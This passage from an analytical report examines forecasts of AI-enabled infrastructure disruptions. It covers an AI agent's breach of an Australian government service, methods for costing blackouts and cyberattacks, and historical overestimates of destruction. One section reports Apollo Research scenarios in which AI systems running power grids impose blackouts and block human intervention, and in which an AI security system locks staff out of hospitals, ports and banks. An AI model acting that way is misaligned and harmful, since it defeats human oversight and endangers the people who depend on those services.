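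The Australian messages support that second objection. Information Age quotes messages from before 20 September in which officials check the flaw and worry that OpenAI might go public first. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The officials were withholding information, but in these messages they seem concerned about accuracy and publicity, and show no sign of expecting disorder.

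Officials can also overstate threats. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) criticises the language of "cyber-Armageddon", which it says raises fear without making people better prepared and makes states such as Russia look stronger than they are. It discusses a British minister's warning that Russia could turn off the lights for millions of people. Such speeches are hard to explain if fear of panic always leads to secrecy. Forecasters are safer asking what a particular official stands to lose by speaking or by staying silent.

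### Emergency powers and politics in 2026

On 26 August 2026, a week after the warning about AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers, President Trump declared a national emergency over the US power grid. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns equipment from abroad rather than a blackout, and it mentions AI only as one reason the country depends more on electricity.

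The order lets the energy secretary block purchases of foreign-made equipment for power stations and high-voltage networks if hostile states could use it for sabotage or cut off the supply. The secretary can also order companies to isolate, disconnect or remove equipment already in use. The secretary must first consider the effect on reliability and whether secure replacements are available. Like a precautionary shutdown but on a larger scale, a hasty order to disconnect large transformers, which are slow to replace, could cause the power shortage it was meant to prevent.

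An earlier attempt had little lasting effect. The National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) recounts that Trump signed a similar order in May 2020. The Department of Energy issued one main prohibition under it, in December 2020. The next administration revoked the prohibition in April 2021 and later let the emergency lapse. Rules under the new order are due within 120 days, by 24 December 2026. It is unclear whether the law allows the government to remove equipment that an American utility owns outright. Because the declaration alone changes little, a forecast of the order's effects should start from the rules and the first decisions made under them.

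In Australia, a breach that did very little direct harm drew a large political response. Albanese telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain, and the government set up a taskforce. By late November it was planning dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. Albanese had announced the breach in New York, the same week he was urging the United Nations to rein in AI. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) notes the timing but offers no evidence that he chose the date for that reason. Australia was one of more than 20 countries that signed a joint call for global AI standards, while Trump used his own speech at the United Nations to attack calls for brakes on AI. Governments can therefore respond to the same kind of incident in opposite ways.

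Australia is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a rule would make later statistics hard to compare with earlier ones. If 100 incidents happen in a year and organisations report a fifth of them, the official count is 20. If the true number then falls to 60 but the rule raises the share reported to four-fifths, the count rises to 48, and the problem appears to have more than doubled.

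### What would show a lasting loss of trust

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites a survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The survey dates from August, before the public knew about the Medicare breach, so it is only a baseline. Researchers would have to repeat the question several months later, and again after a year or so, to find out whether any change lasted.

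They would also need to compare Australia with a similar country that had no such breach. Suppose the share of people who see AI as a risk rises from 44 to 52 per cent in Australia and from 40 to 46 per cent in the other country. If opinion in the two countries would otherwise have moved together, the breach would account for at most about 2 of the 8 percentage points in Australia. With 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference that small.

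Experiments suggest that some loss of trust is likely at first. *The Hidden Threat of Cyber-Attacks* (Shandler and Gomez, 2022) found that exposure to a ransomware attack on a Düsseldorf hospital lowered Germans' confidence in their government. It did not show that the effect would persist for years.

Changes in behaviour would be stronger evidence of lasting distrust than opinions. In an earlier Australian case, about 2.5 million people, roughly one in ten of those eligible, had refused a national digital health record by early 2019 after a public dispute about privacy. If many more Australians cancelled their records or went back to paper claims in the year after September 2026, and kept doing so after the story left the news, that would be good evidence of lasting distrust in the service. It would still be weak evidence about trust in AI, because people may blame the government for a badly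 protected website more than they blame the company whose agent got into it.

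## Counting the costs and deaths, and how long it takes

Analysts estimate the cost of a disruption in three main ways. They can multiply the electricity users went without by a cost per unit, calculate how losses spread from one industry to another, or compare the accounts of affected firms with those of similar firms. Deaths have to be counted separately, and the first official number is often far too low. Cost and death figures can both change for years, so whether a forecast looks right may depend on when someone checks it.

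### Pricing the electricity that users did not get

The value of lost load is the estimated cost to users of each unit of electricity they wanted and did not get. Economists usually estimate it by asking households and firms what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by dividing the value of what firms produce by the electricity they use. The cost of a blackout is then

cost = unserved electricity × value of lost load

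If 1,000 homes that each draw 1.2 kilowatts lose power for ten hours, they go without 12 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. At $10,000 per MWh, the outage costs $120,000, or $120 per home.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used this method in a study of loss of control, meaning events in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In one scenario, AI systems that run power grids impose ever longer blackouts to balance supply and demand, and some eventually block human intervention. The study assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the EU and the US would go unmet for three months, or about 82 to 246 million MWh. The lower amount would cost $0.82 trillion at $10,000 per MWh, and the higher amount would cost $3.69 trillion at $15,000 per MWh. The study averaged the two to get $2.26 trillion. Its appendix prints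 the lower cost as $0.82 billion, but multiplying its own figures gives $0.82 trillion.

The unit cost in this sum is based on outages of 8 to 16 hours, and it is unlikely to stay the same for three months. Firms can buy generators and move work to the hours when they have power, which lowers the cost of each missing MWh. But fuel and other stocks run out, which raises it. The total would fall to about $1.3 trillion if the unit cost halved after the first two weeks, and rise to about $4.2 trillion if it doubled then.

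The harm also depends on how the shortfall is distributed. A 5 per cent shortfall over three months could mean that everyone in the EU and the US loses power for 72 minutes a day, or that about 40 million people have none at all. The amount of undelivered electricity is the same in both cases, but the second would do far more harm.

The high end looks doubtful when compared with national output. The US share is $2.2 trillion, about 30 per cent of what the US economy produces in three months, for a 15 per cent shortage of electricity. This isn't impossible, because the value of lost load includes households' losses, which output figures leave out. But in the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's government ordered large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak weekday demand by 15 per cent. Carmakers closed on Thursdays and Fridays and worked at weekends,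 and the Japanese economy grew that quarter as it recovered from the earthquake. Those firms had weeks of notice and only had to cut their peak use, so an AI system that caused blackouts without warning would do more damage than the Japanese order.

GovAI's $100 billion scenario implies a much lower cost per MWh. At average American consumption, 100 million people without power for a week would miss about 22 million MWh. The cost is therefore roughly $4,600 per MWh, less than half the lowest value that Stix and colleagues used.

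Stix and colleagues also estimated the cost of an AI security system locking staff out of American hospitals, ports and banks, by scaling up the damage from two hurricanes. Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87 per cent of the island's yearly output. The same share of US output is $25.4 trillion, which they used as an upper bound. They derived a lower bound of $1.28 trillion from Hurricane Sandy and averaged the two to get $13.3 trillion. However, much of Maria's damage was to buildings and power lines, which a lockout would leave standing. The average also depends almost entirely on the upper bound, because the lower one is so much smaller. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by a factor of 20, would be $5.7 trillion.

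### How losses pass from one industry to another

A value of lost load puts all the damage into one number. An input-output model shows where the damage falls, using a table of how much each industry depends on the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and engineers later adapted them to infrastructure failures. The basic equation is

q = Aq + c

Here q lists the share of normal output that each sector loses, c lists the direct losses, and A is the table of how much each sector depends on the others. A sector's total loss is its direct loss plus what it loses because other sectors are producing less.

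Suppose an attack directly costs the electricity sector 10 per cent of its output. Each 1 per cent that electricity loses costs manufacturing 0.4 per cent, and each 1 per cent that manufacturing loses costs electricity 0.2 per cent, perhaps because power stations are short of spare parts. With electricity as sector 1 and manufacturing as sector 2, the equations are

q₁ = 0.2q₂ + 0.10

q₂ = 0.4q₁

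Substituting the second equation into the first gives q₁ = 0.10/(1 − 0.08), so electricity loses 10.9 per cent and manufacturing 4.3 per cent. The extra 0.9 percentage points in electricity come from the loop between the two sectors. The initial 10 per cent loss in electricity reduces manufacturing by 4 per cent, which reduces electricity by another 0.8 per cent, and so on in smaller and smaller steps.

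A sector that loses a smaller percentage of its output can still lose more money. If electricity normally produces $10 million a day and manufacturing $100 million, the direct loss is $1 million a day. The total loss is $5.4 million a day, of which manufacturing bears $4.3 million.

The equation gives the losses after every knock-on effect has occurred, but not how long that takes. A factory with two weeks' stock of parts loses nothing in the first two weeks, so the model overstates the cost of a short outage. It also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the disruption, but in many processes they don't. An aluminium smelter can survive a brief power cut, but one ten-hour cut does far more damage than ten one-hour cuts, because the metal starts to solidify in the pots after several hours and restarting them can take months.

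### What NotPetya cost

After an attack, researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by looking at what happened to real firms. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that wiped data from computers, through Ukrainian tax software. It reached several multinationals through their Ukrainian offices. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identified eight listed companies that had reported costs, which totalled $1.8 billion. The largest were $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at the delivery company FedEx and $300 million at the shipping line Maersk.

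Crosignani and colleagues then looked for losses among 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these companies. A fall in a customer's profits proves little by itself, because its whole industry may have had a bad year. So they compared affected firms with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not deal with the eight:

effect = change at affected firms − change at comparable firms

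The disruption reduced customers' profits as a share of assets by 1.3 percentage points, or about a quarter of a typical firm's profits. Across all customers, the lost profits totaled $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss. The disruption had no significant effect on suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

The $7.3 billion figure is imprecise. The estimate of 1.3 points has a standard error of 0.6, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. If customers' total losses are proportional to that estimate, their interval runs from under $1 billion to about $14 billion.

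Customers of companies hit by NotPetya lost no profits if they had at least five suppliers in the same industry as the company hit. This makes the attack a doubtful guide to infrastructure failures, because a factory can call another shipping line when one fails, but most households and businesses have only one water main. Forecasters who apply the fourfold ratio to a water or power failure may therefore underestimate the total.

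*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI report, gives reasons why the study's estimate could be too high or too low. When a company can't deliver, its rivals may make the sale. If those rivals are in the comparison group, the method counts their gain as an additional loss. Suppose an affected customer loses $10 million and a rival gains $4 million. The net loss to society is $6 million, but the comparison gives $14 million.

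Some sales are also delayed rather than lost. The German company Beiersdorf, one of the eight, reported that €35 million of sales had moved from the second quarter of 2017 to the third. Anyone who looked only at the second quarter would have counted them as lost. Companies don't recover the money they spend on repairs, such as replacing computers.

The study's estimate is too low in another respect, because it omits Ukrainian companies, governments and hospitals, although three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that including everyone would raise the total to about $17 billion. They also started from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack had cost his country 0.5 per cent of its yearly output, and got only $2.6 billion for the world. They settle on a cost of around $10 billion, but treat $3 billion as plausible. They add that dollar figures understate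 the harm in Ukraine, where incomes were a tenth or less of those in the other affected countries, so losing the same amount hurt people more.

### When estimates of one attack differ by a factor of 60

NotPetya is the best-documented case of a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Most published estimates of what worms have cost come without any method. At one hearing in the US Congress in November 2003, the figures for a worm called SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. A later list of losses compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer put SoBig's cost at $65 billion. He deliberately chose the highest estimates to show that even these made cyberattacks less costly than many people claimed, so using his list as a neutral record would inflate forecasts.

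Many of the highest early figures came from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its model secret and had a commercial reason to attract attention. Its numbers imply that the cost of major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a yearly survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise in losses. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

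Estimates can also differ because they count different things. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 disrupted hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). Academic researchers valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million, while the health department's estimate was £92 million, most of it for computer repairs and support. Either could be right for its own purpose, but extrapolating from them widens the gap. If the NHS had suffered in proportion to the rest of the world economy, the lower figure would imply a global cost of $4.4 billion and the higher one $68 billion. Halstead and Righetti think a global cost of $1 billion to $4 billion is credible.

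Totals for all cybercrime are also hard to use. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviewed 27 estimates and arrived at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised that total by a fifth, or $100 billion, the new figure would still fall well within the interval. Even a $10 billion attack on a power grid would add only 2 per cent. Forecasters will learn more about whether AI is making disruptions more expensive from a few well-measured attacks than from the yearly total.

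### How adaptation lowers the cost

The largest uncertainty in forecasting the cost of a blackout may be how people adapt to it. USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, describes a simulation by Adam Rose, Gbadebo Oladosu and Shu-Yi Liao of a terrorist attack that blacks out Los Angeles for two weeks. The blackout would cost businesses $20.5 billion if they did nothing to adapt, but $2.8 billion, or 86 per cent less, if they adapted in several ways.

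Most of the saving comes from making up production after the power returns. A factory that loses two weeks' output and can then run 20 per cent above its normal rate catches up in ten weeks. A factory that was already at full capacity can't do this, and a restaurant can't later sell the meals its customers missed. Rose and his colleagues also let prices change and firms switch between inputs, which the simple input-output equation leaves out, and found moderate knock-on losses.

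The $2.8 billion should be read as close to the best case. Two weeks without power would also stop much of the water supply and drain fuel stocks, so many workers might be unable to come in and catch up on lost work. Less outside help would be available in a national blackout. The figure also covers only business losses, not deaths or the hardship of living without power.

Maersk's response to the NotPetya attack suggests that adaptation on this scale is possible. The company took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. In the meantime, staff did much of the company's usual work by hand, and the volume of goods fell by only 20 per cent, though Maersk still lost $300 million.

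*Improving Catastrophe Modeling for Business Interruption Insurance Needs* (Rose and Huyck, 2012) describes models of property damage as well developed but models of business interruption as still in their infancy. One reason is that the loss from an interruption depends on decisions that firms and governments make during the recovery, which insurers have found hard to predict. An engineer can estimate in advance how much wind a factory's roof will withstand, but not whether the factory's customers will wait for it to reopen.

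### The Lloyd's scenario of 2015

The best-known estimate of what a cyberattack on the American grid would cost comes from *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, attackers use malware to damage generators, and 93 million people in the north-eastern United States lose power. In the mildest version, according to Fortune (2015), they disable 50 of the region's nearly 700 generators and cause a blackout of about four days. The loss is $243 billion. If they disable twice as many generators, the loss rises to about $1 trillion.

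The mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario costs about $650 per person per day, compared with $143 in GovAI's scenario. At GovAI's rate, it would cost $53 billion. Lloyd's included indirect losses, which may explain part of the difference. But different assumptions about how businesses would cope could be enough to explain a gap of this size, which is less than fivefold. Rose's study of Los Angeles found a larger gap between losses with no adaptation and losses with a great deal of it.

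Insurance covers little of the loss. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015) puts insurers' share of the $1 trillion at $71.1 billion, or 7 per cent. Insurers usually publish estimates of their own losses long before governments publish estimates, but these early figures leave out most of the disaster's cost.

Cambridge called the attack improbable but technically possible. Lloyd's thought it well within the range of disasters that insurers must plan for, which extends to those expected once in 200 years. At that rate, there would be a 95 per cent chance of no such attack in the 11 years since the report, so the absence of one is almost no evidence against the estimate. There is also little evidence for it, since no cyberattack is known to have caused a blackout in the US. Lloyd's warned that scenarios are not predictions, but this one is useful for testing whether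 an insurer could pay its claims. Some people quote $1 trillion as the expected cost of a grid attack, but that figure comes from the scenario's most extreme version.

Researchers can check such scenarios against long blackouts caused by storms. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compares fears about cyber blackouts with what happened after hurricanes. The comparison is imperfect because hurricanes also wreck homes and roads, which makes them more costly than a blackout alone, but people usually have several days' warning and can stock up, which reduces the harm.

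### Why early counts of deaths are too low

| Event | Early count | Later count | Delay before the later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York blackout, August 2003 | About 6 deaths | About 90 deaths | More than 8 years |
| Hurricane Maria, September 2017 | 64 deaths | 2,975 deaths | 11 months |
| Synnovis cyberattack, June 2024 | No known deaths | 1 death | 1 year |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | $1.8 billion at eight firms | $9.1 billion with their customers | About 3 years |

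Puerto Rico's official toll from Hurricane Maria was 64 at the end of 2017. It came mainly from death certificates that mentioned the storm. If a man with lung disease dies because his oxygen machine has no power, his doctor may write only the name of the disease. Statisticians avoid this problem by counting everyone who died, whatever the cause:

excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected without the event

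Excess deaths are the deaths that occurred minus the deaths that would normally be expected. The first number is a count, but the second is an estimate, and it was unusually difficult to make in Puerto Rico because so many people had left. Suppose an island would normally have 10,000 deaths in six months, but 5 per cent of the population leaves early on. If those people were typical of the rest, only about 9,500 deaths would be expected. If 11,000 people die, the excess is about 1,500, whereas an estimate that ignored the departures would put it at 1,000.

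Researchers at George Washington University made an adjustment of this kind in *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* (2018). They estimated 2,975 excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018, with a 95 per cent interval of 2,658 to 3,290. On 28 August 2018 the governor adopted this figure, which was 46 times the earlier toll.

Three months earlier, Kishore, Marqués and colleagues had published a higher estimate in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). They surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of December. Newspapers repeated that number widely, but it was based on only 38 deaths in the surveyed households. Its confidence interval ran from 793 to 8,498, so the two studies are consistent. Families in the survey blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.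 Power cuts, blocked roads and closed clinics all contributed to the interruptions, so neither study shows how many people the blackout itself killed.

New York's blackout of August 2003 gives a cleaner estimate, because no storm came with it. Power was back across the city in little more than a day, and officials at first linked about six deaths there to the outage. In *Lights Out: Impact of the August 2003 Power Outage on Mortality in New York, NY* (2012), Anderson and Bell compared deaths during the outage with those on similar days, allowing for the heat. They found that deaths from accidents were 122 per cent higher than expected and deaths from disease 25 per cent higher, or about 90 extra deaths in total.

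Counting excess deaths works only when enough people are affected. New York would normally have had about 320 deaths in two days, give or take about 18 by chance, so an excess of 90 stands out. In a town that expects 20 deaths, the same proportional rise would add five or six, but chance alone moves the count by four or five. Nobody could tell from that count whether the blackout had killed anyone. Small outages could therefore cause many deaths in total that go undetected unless researchers pool the figures from many towns.

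Hospitals that review a patient's care in detail can sometimes find a death that statistics would miss. On 3 June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that tests blood for several large London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. In June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation of the patient's care found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. There may have been other such deaths, because reviewers look only at cases that somebody has reported.

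A forecast that adds deaths to financial losses must put a dollar value on each life, and the total can depend mostly on that value. US transport officials use about $13 million when they judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, Hurricane Maria's 2,975 deaths come to about $39 billion. For scenarios in which AI causes mass deaths, Stix and colleagues followed an earlier author and used $50,000, which would put the same deaths at about $149 million. Forecasting deaths and financial losses separately is clearer and lets readers weigh one against the other.

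### When a stoppage reaches the national accounts

At the end of August 2025 a cyberattack led Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its computers, and its British factories made no cars for about five weeks. The case shows how long official statistics take to register a stoppage, and how much of its effect is still visible when they do, although car plants are not critical infrastructure and nobody has reported that the attackers used AI.

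The first careful estimate came on 22 October, when the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost at £1.9 billion and said that more than 5,000 organisations had suffered. On 13 November, 73 days after production stopped, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported that vehicle manufacturing had fallen by 28.6 per cent in September. That took 0.17 percentage points off national output, which fell by 0.1 per cent and would otherwise probably have risen slightly.

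Britain produces about £250 billion worth of goods and services a month, so 0.17 per cent is a little over £0.4 billion. The Centre's figure is more than four times as high, but it also covers the weeks after September, the slow return to normal production and the losses of suppliers and dealers. The ONS figure covers one month of one industry and includes only the value that British factories add, not the imported parts in each car.

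Output statistics also show some of the recovery. In January 2026 the ONS reported that vehicle manufacturing had risen by about a quarter in November as the factories got back to normal. If they later build extra cars to make up for lost production, the loss over the year will be smaller than the September figures suggest. To measure the lasting cost, analysts need the figures for those later months and the revisions the ONS makes as more firms send in their returns.

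Most disruptions will be too small to show up in national output data. An attack a quarter as damaging would have taken about 0.04 percentage points off monthly output, too little to stand out in a figure that the ONS rounds to one decimal place. Output data can therefore show that a very large disruption was costly, but a normal month does not rule out a loss of £100 million.

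## Errors that recur in forecasts of destruction

No known AI-enabled disruption has been large enough to test forecasts of a disaster. But for more than a century people have predicted what blockades, bombs and, later, hackers would do to modern societies, and historians can compare many of those predictions with what happened. *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) gives the early example of the banker Ivan Bloch, who argued in 1899 that modern war had become impossible because industrial countries depended so heavily on trade that it would quickly bring famine. The First World War began 15 years later and lasted more than four years.

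### Extrapolating from a few air raids

In 1937 British planners assumed that a 60-day German air attack might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole of the Second World War. In his chapter *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss traces the estimate to 1924, when the Air Staff looked at 16 night raids on London in 1917 and 1918. About 21 tons of bombs had killed or injured 1,088 people in those raids, or roughly 50 per ton. As Germany's air force grew, officials multiplied ever larger tonnages by 50, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from.

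The figure for casualties per ton was poor even for those 16 raids. Two of them, which together dropped seven and a half tons of bombs, caused more than 40 per cent of the casualties. The total also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt or killed in a rush to a shelter. Another official source put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons. Using that tonnage and excluding those 158 people lowers the rate to about 38 per ton.

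The planners also had larger samples. Another of Titmuss's chapters, *The Expected Attack*, gives 16 casualties per ton for all the German air raids on Britain in the First World War. In 1938 officials took an even higher rate, 72 per ton, from a few raids on Barcelona that March. About six months later the Home Office received figures for nearly all the wartime bombing of the city, which gave about 17 per ton.

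The actual rate for night raids on large British cities was 15 to 20, according to Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress*, so both larger samples were close. The British sample was close partly by luck, because it included thinly populated places where a bomb was less likely to hit anyone.

The Air Staff also overestimated the tonnage of bombs Germany would drop. It expected nearly 10,000 tons to fall on London in the first fortnight, more than piloted aircraft dropped on the city in the entire war. Errors in the tonnage and the casualty rate multiply, so if each is three times too high, the estimated casualties are nine times too high, even though neither assumption looks absurd on its own.

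### Expecting the German economy to collapse

On 25 May 1940, with France close to defeat, the heads of Britain's armed forces, who made up the Chiefs of Staff Committee, considered how the country might fight on alone. Their paper, *British Strategy in a Certain Eventuality* (1940), includes three dated forecasts from the Ministry of Economic Warfare. The outcomes reported below are based on the historian Sebastian Cox's introduction to the paper.

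| Forecast | Expected by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread food shortages in industrial Europe, including parts of Germany | Winter 1940–41 | Shortages on that scale came very late in the war |
| Lack of oil weakens Germany's military hold on Europe | Winter 1940–41 | Captured stocks replaced the oil Germany had used; its production rose until 1944 |
| Germany struggles to replace military equipment, and many European factories stand idle | Mid-1941 | Germany launched a massive invasion of the Soviet Union |

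The Chiefs of Staff wrote that Britain's only hope of bringing Germany down depended on the economic forecast being substantially accurate, so they had a strong reason to want it to be true. They also did not foresee that Germany would invade the Soviet Union, or how brutally it would take food from the territory it occupied there.

Bombing didn't bring a quick collapse of the German war economy either. Harrison notes that by the summer of 1944, German war production was more than three times its level in early 1942. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) found that the economy had a lot of slack. Many factories worked only one shift a day, civilians had large stocks of household goods, and unused machines could replace damaged ones.

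Output can rise during a bombing campaign and still be lower than it would have been without the bombing. British researchers tested for this by comparing 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped damage. Harrison reports that between April 1943 and June 1944 total output in the bombed towns fell short of the others by 13.7 per cent, but the bombed towns lost only 6 per cent of their war production. The Germans had learned to shift the losses onto civilian industry.

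The results were different when the Allies concentrated on oil. In May 1944 they began heavy attacks on synthetic fuel plants, which were too complex to break up and move. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, monthly output fell from 316,000 tons before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs and new underground plants. The largest plant, Leuna, was often running again within days, but the Allies bombed it 22 times, and it averaged 9 per cent of its capacity for the rest of the war.

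Attacks on railways and canals then stopped coal and parts from reaching factories. Railway workers loaded about 900,000 freight wagons in one week of August 1944, but only 214,000 in a week of early March 1945. Anyone who concluded from the failures of 1943 that industrial economies always adapt would have been badly wrong a year later. Adaptation takes time and spare capacity, and repeated attacks can use up both. After a cyberattack, recovery depends largely on whether the attackers can get back in after each repair.

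The earlier false alarms left later reports of a German oil shortage open to doubt. When the Ministry of Economic Warfare later announced that German oil production had fallen to half of what the armed forces needed, Time's *For What It Is Worth* introduced the news as an "old, hitherto wishful story". The article described heavy damage to the synthetic plants and Romanian refineries, which fits the summer of 1944, when the shortage was real.

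### Treating capability as intent

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told the US Congress that an "electronic Pearl Harbor" was waiting to happen. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and in February 2026 he told Axios that AI tools would be powerful enough to "paralyze a country". In those 35 years the United States has suffered serious data thefts and some costly shutdowns, but no cyberattack comparable to Pearl Harbor.

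The supposed attacker kept changing. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* recounts that Americans worried mainly about foreign spies in the 1980s and about terrorists and other non-state groups in the 1990s. Attention then moved to hostile states, back to terrorists after September 2001, and to Saddam Hussein's Iraq before the 2003 war. If each warning had come from evidence about a particular group's plans, people would probably have become less worried when that group did nothing, rather than finding another attacker to fear.

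Few of these warnings had a deadline, but in December 2002 the market research company IDC predicted that a major act of cyberterrorism would disrupt the economy in 2003 and bring down the internet for at least a day or two. The next month, a worm called Slammer slowed much of the internet and put thousands of cash machines out of service. The worst was over within hours, and nobody has linked the worm to terrorists.

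In CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), technology policy specialist James Lewis attributes the absence of a catastrophe mainly to attackers' motives. Like GovAI, he argues that fear of retaliation restrains the most capable states, in this case Russia and China. They prefer spying and political pressure short of war. Criminals with the necessary skills have little reason to black out a city, since it would earn them almost nothing.

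Some of the warnings were never meant as forecasts. Lewis recounts that a man who wrote one of the first reports on the subject was later asked why he had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor when it was clear that none was coming. He replied that he had hoped to scare people into action. Counting such a warning as a failed forecast would make forecasters seem less accurate than they are, but it would be a bigger mistake to take the warning as an honest estimate when it is published.

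Intent can also change much faster than capability. Lewis expected Iran to cause major damage with cyberattacks only once it had decided on a major armed conflict with the United States, and the suspected Iranian attacks of 2026 did come during a war.

### Treating access as effect in Ukraine

In early 2022, many analysts expected a Russian invasion of Ukraine to begin with devastating cyberattacks, because Russian hackers had already blacked out parts of the country twice. In February, Keith Alexander, a former head of the US National Security Agency, warned in the Financial Times that cyber warfare in Ukraine threatened the global system.

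About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network. Other Russian cyberattacks wiped data from government computers. But Ukraine's electricity stayed on and its government kept communicating. In April, Ukrainian defenders stopped an attempt to switch off high-voltage substations. Russia later did far more damage to the grid with missiles and drones than it had with cyberattacks.

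Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers can rarely act quickly, do great damage and stay in control all at once, because they have to work secretly inside systems that somebody else controls. If they hurry, they learn less about the system and make more mistakes. If they aim for a larger effect, they are more likely to be caught or to lose control of it. For example, the 2016 attack on Kyiv's grid used more sophisticated software than the 2015 attack, but the power was off for only about an hour.

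On 8 February 2022, about two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk published *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*, which argued that cyberattacks were unlikely to decide the conflict. Because this prediction was made in advance and held up, it supports the theory more strongly than an explanation fitted to events afterwards would.

Others attribute the outcome to Ukraine's years of practice, a lot of foreign help, and its government's decision to move important data to servers abroad. Russia may also have wanted to keep networks intact because it expected to control them within days. David Cattler and Daniel Black of NATO argued in *The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar* (2022) that Russia's cyberattacks were more extensive and more useful to its army than outsiders realised. Jon Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) concluded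 that the attacks may have helped modestly at the start but did negligible damage afterwards.

These explanations lead to different forecasts for the next war. If Maschmeyer is right, a sudden and decisive cyberattack would be unlikely almost anywhere. If Ukraine's preparation limited the damage, a less prepared country could suffer much more.

Cyberattacks early in the war in Ukraine had less effect than expected, but a serious one came later. In December 2023, almost two years into the war, hackers wrecked much of the computer network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Around 24 million subscribers lost service, some of them for days. The attack took months of preparation. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May.

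### The year 2000 bug and the problem of prevention

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. The economist Edward Yardeni gave a 70 per cent chance that the resulting failures would cause a worldwide recession. The US Commerce Department estimated that American organisations alone spent about $100 billion on repairs and preparations. Few serious failures occurred, and the world economy grew by more than 4 per cent in 2000.

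The Y2K bug caused a computer at a hospital in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from a test for the risk of Down's syndrome. Engineers who had worked on fixing the bug argued that there would have been many more such cases without the repairs. The economist John Quiggin disagreed in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), pointing out that countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare also had little trouble.

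A quiet January can't settle this dispute, because both sides would have expected one. A forecaster might think it equally likely that repairs fixed a serious bug and that the bug was never serious. If the chance of a quiet January was 90 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second, seeing one lowers the forecaster's probability that the bug was serious only from 50 to 48 per cent.

Places that made few repairs are much more informative. If they had a 20 per cent chance of a quiet January with a serious bug and a 90 per cent chance with a minor one, the fact that January was quiet lowers the probability that the bug was serious to 17 per cent. But many of them used software that its makers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. If those corrections raised the chance of a quiet January with a serious bug from 20 to 60 per cent, the probability that the bug was serious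 falls only to 38 per cent. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much these places benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

Quiggin's evidence is a good reason to doubt that all the Y2K spending was necessary, but Yardeni's failed forecast doesn't show that none of it was. If AI companies restrict what their models can do for hackers and no large attack follows, it will be similarly hard to tell whether the restrictions were needed. Forecasters can reduce this difficulty by stating beforehand what they expect with and without the restrictions.

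### When forecasters expected too little

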